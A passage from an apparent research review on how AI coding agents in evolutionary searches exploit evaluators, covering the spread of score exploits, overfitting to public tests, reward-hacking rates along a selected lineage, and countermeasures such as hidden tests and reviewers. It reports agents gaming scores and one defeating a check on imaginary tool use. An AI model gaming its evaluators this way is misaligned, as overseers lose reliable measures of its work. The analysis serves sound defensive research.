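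Ishibashi and colleagues say that the reviewer improved the stronger model's results, but the best valid scores don't support this. Reviewing also used tokens, so the search with the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs. With the weaker model, there were no exploits to remove, so the reviewer only used part of the budget.

For the runs without a reviewer, Ishibashi and colleagues removed every score above 3 before reporting the best one. An exploit that scored 2.7 would have passed this filter, although none of the reported results is that high. They applied the filter only after the search, so exploits could still become parents.

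Ishibashi and colleagues predict that a single exploit could dominate parent selection and spread until further search is pointless. They didn't measure this spread, and their results don't rule it out, because the best valid score could have come from the run with fewer exploits or from before an exploit appeared.

The flagged shares are better evidence of how often exploits arise. A flagged program can't have children, so unless the reviewer missed an exploit in an ancestor, each flagged exploit arose independently. At a constant rate of 7.8%, the first exploit would appear after about 13 programs on average, and at 16.6%, after about six. The higher rate came from agents that could search past attempts. This access might let an exploit spread between unrelated programs, but two runs per condition are too few to establish that.

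They conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. The comparison supports this for these two models, but what a model can do during the search also seems to matter. When the stronger model wrote programs through OpenEvolve in single calls, without running or inspecting anything, it produced about 1,500 programs per run, and none scored above 2.55.

### What 121 recorded searches reveal about persistence

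In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (May 2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues released EvoTrace, a record of 121 searches by OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and two other systems. The searches covered six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems, and each ran for 100 iterations. The data include every program's code, score and parent.

The median number of steps from the starting program to the final best was 6 on the mathematical tasks and 4 on the contest problems, so most of the roughly 100 programs in a search contributed nothing to the winner's code.

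Lineage depth gives a rough idea of how long the best program's ancestors had to remain available. The best program typically appeared about three-quarters of the way through a mathematical search and halfway through a contest search. Dividing those times by the median depths gives about 12 iterations per step in both cases. Depth doesn't measure how long programs stay in an archive, because an ancestor could have left soon after producing the next one or stayed until the end.

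Pelleriti and colleagues also found that about 30% of the lines added during a search were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier. The share grew over time in 118 of the 121 searches. Deleted lines typically came back after about five iterations. In one search, the same setting for an optimisation routine disappeared and returned twice. (An appendix says that the total also includes lines that returned with different numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing, so the share of exact copies may be lower.)

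In these returns, the line had already gone from that lineage and a language model wrote it again, so they don't show that the archive retained anything. They suggest that a piece of code can keep reappearing because the model tends to write it, whatever the archive's rules. Pelleriti and colleagues found further signs of this. They took 36 programs that had set a new best score and gave a model the original prompt ten times for each. The model almost never reproduced the program exactly, but the new versions typically reached about 76% of its score. An exploit removed from the archive may therefore soon return.

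#### Public gains that failed on private tests

The most relevant result for gamed scores comes from the contest problems, where the search scored programs on public test cases but the contest itself used private ones. For 30 combinations of search system and problem, Pelleriti and colleagues used the private tests to re-score each program that had held the best public score during the search. In nine of the 30, the final program did worse on the private tests than the program the search had started from, despite its higher public score. Private scores improved in nine or ten of the 30, depending on which of the paper's two tables is correct, and didn't change in the rest.

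On one problem, OpenEvolve's final program gained 1,606 contest rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610. On another, three of the four systems ended with a worse private score.

A program that overfits the public cases has the same kind of advantage as an exploit, even if its code contains no trick. It gets the same inflated score each time the search repeats those cases, so a rule that keeps the highest public score will keep it. The overfitted programs in Pelleriti and colleagues' study are direct evidence that a program with a repeatably inflated score can survive selection to the end of a search. But the study didn't measure how long these programs stayed in the archive or how many descendants inherited the overfitting.

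### Does selection remove costly safeguards?

Safeguards can lower a program's score while making it more valuable, which is the reverse of what exploits do. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that selection will gradually remove safeguards, even if no one attacks the system or intends this outcome. Checking inputs, filtering outputs and asking for permission all take time and can block some attempts at a task. Unless the score rewards safety, versions without these checks will score higher and have more descendants.

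The argument is plausible, but Lin and colleagues don't measure how quickly safeguards become rarer, which depends on the archive's rules. Suppose a safeguard lowers a coding agent's score from 50% to 48%. A search that keeps only the best agent will drop the safer one as soon as it measures the difference accurately. Under the DGM's rules, the safer agent would stay in the archive permanently, and its weight in the draw for parents would be only 10% lower than the other agent's if both had the same number of working children. Safeguards would still become rarer over many generations, but much more slowly.

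AIDE², a system from Weco AI that rewrites the code of an AI research agent, provides evidence in the other direction. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-day run in which the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Each accepted rewrite became the next agent to improve. AIDE² kept one incumbent rather than choosing parents from a diverse archive, so its accepted agents form a single line of descent.

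Srikanth and colleagues then tested three agents from this line on a kind of task that had not been used in selection. The agents had to speed up kernels, small pieces of code that run on graphics processors. While working, an agent could see only how fast a kernel ran in isolation. The researchers later put the kernel into a program that trains a neural network. They counted it as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but lost over half of that speed-up in training, or crashed.

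| Agent | Reward hacking on 38 combinations of kernel and training program |
|---|---:|
| Initial agent | 55% |
| Accepted at step 47 | 39% |
| Accepted at step 85 (final) | 32% |
| Agent engineered by people | 39% |

The fall from 55% to 32% is a change from 21 combinations to 12. If the combinations were independent, chance would produce a difference that large around 5% of the time. The fall also comes from only one of the three complete runs. Still, it was measured along a selected lineage, and it is in the opposite direction to what Lin and colleagues' argument might suggest.

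The two can be reconciled because AIDE² gave agents public scores to work with but used private data to select which agents' code survived. An agent that habitually wrote code that looked good only on the public test would therefore have been less likely to survive. Lin and colleagues' argument concerns safeguards, such as permission checks, that use resources without raising the score. This experiment didn't measure those safeguards.

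Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites reduced reward hacking. The final agent includes a reminder in every code-writing prompt that private data will decide the score and that the language model should prefer solutions that generalise. It also has a rule for avoiding candidates with one lucky score, but when the researchers replayed the rule on the agent's later runs, it had never changed a choice. The rule probably survived because it was added alongside useful code, so finding a safeguard in a successful lineage isn't evidence that selection favoured it.

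### What different countermeasures change

**Hidden evaluation** changes the score that decides which programs survive. An exploit that adds 30 points to the public score and nothing to the hidden one gives a program no advantage when the search selects on hidden scores. The hidden tests have to be part of selection, as they were in AIDE². Pelleriti and colleagues ran their private tests after the search had ended, so the tests identified bad programs but couldn't stop those programs from becoming parents.

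Hidden tests don't help if they share the public tests' flaw. The DGM's agents never saw the code that checked for imaginary tool use, yet one still defeated it. An agent can also score well on hidden tests by luck. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a rewrite accepted by mistake becomes the starting point for all later rewrites. They therefore also tested the final agent on four outside benchmarks, and it beat the initial agent on all four.

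**Island resets** remove whole populations, and their effect depends on what replaces them. Some resets clear the islands with the lowest scores and restart each with a copy of the best program from a surviving island. This can replace honest islands with copies of an exploit. Suppose one of ten islands has an exploit with an unbeatable score, and each reset clears the worst five. If every cleared island copies its new program from a random survivor, the average number of islands with the exploit rises from one to two after the first reset and to four after the second.

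Restarting from the original program removes the exploit, but also every useful change the lineage has accumulated. Accuracy fell by 0.238 when Yang and Shi started every proposal from the original, which indicates how valuable those changes can be, although an occasional reset is much less drastic. If the evaluator still has the same flaw, a new exploit may soon appear. AlphaEvolve's users avoided this by changing the experiment before they restarted it.

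**Removing flagged programs** before they reproduce, as Vesper does, sets their chance of becoming a parent to zero, but the reviewer has to be very reliable. If a search produces 26 exploits and the reviewer misses one in ten at random, there is about a 94% chance that at least one gets through. Under OpenEvolve's settings, a single exploit is enough to supply most of an island's parents.

Reviewing the children gives the reviewer more chances to catch an exploit it missed in the parent. If its mistakes are random, the reviewer will probably flag one of the first few descendants, but if the exploit fools it the same way each time, the whole lineage will pass.

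When the search discovers an exploit late, removing only the program that introduced it leaves its descendants in the archive with inflated scores. Removing the descendants too discards any real improvements they contain. It is less wasteful to fix the evaluator, re-score every descendant, and keep those that no longer depend on the exploit. Searches that choose parents by their descendants' results, such as the Huxley-Gödel Machine, would also have to recalculate the ancestors' records. Otherwise, an ancestor would keep being selected too often because its descendants had passed tests by using the exploit.
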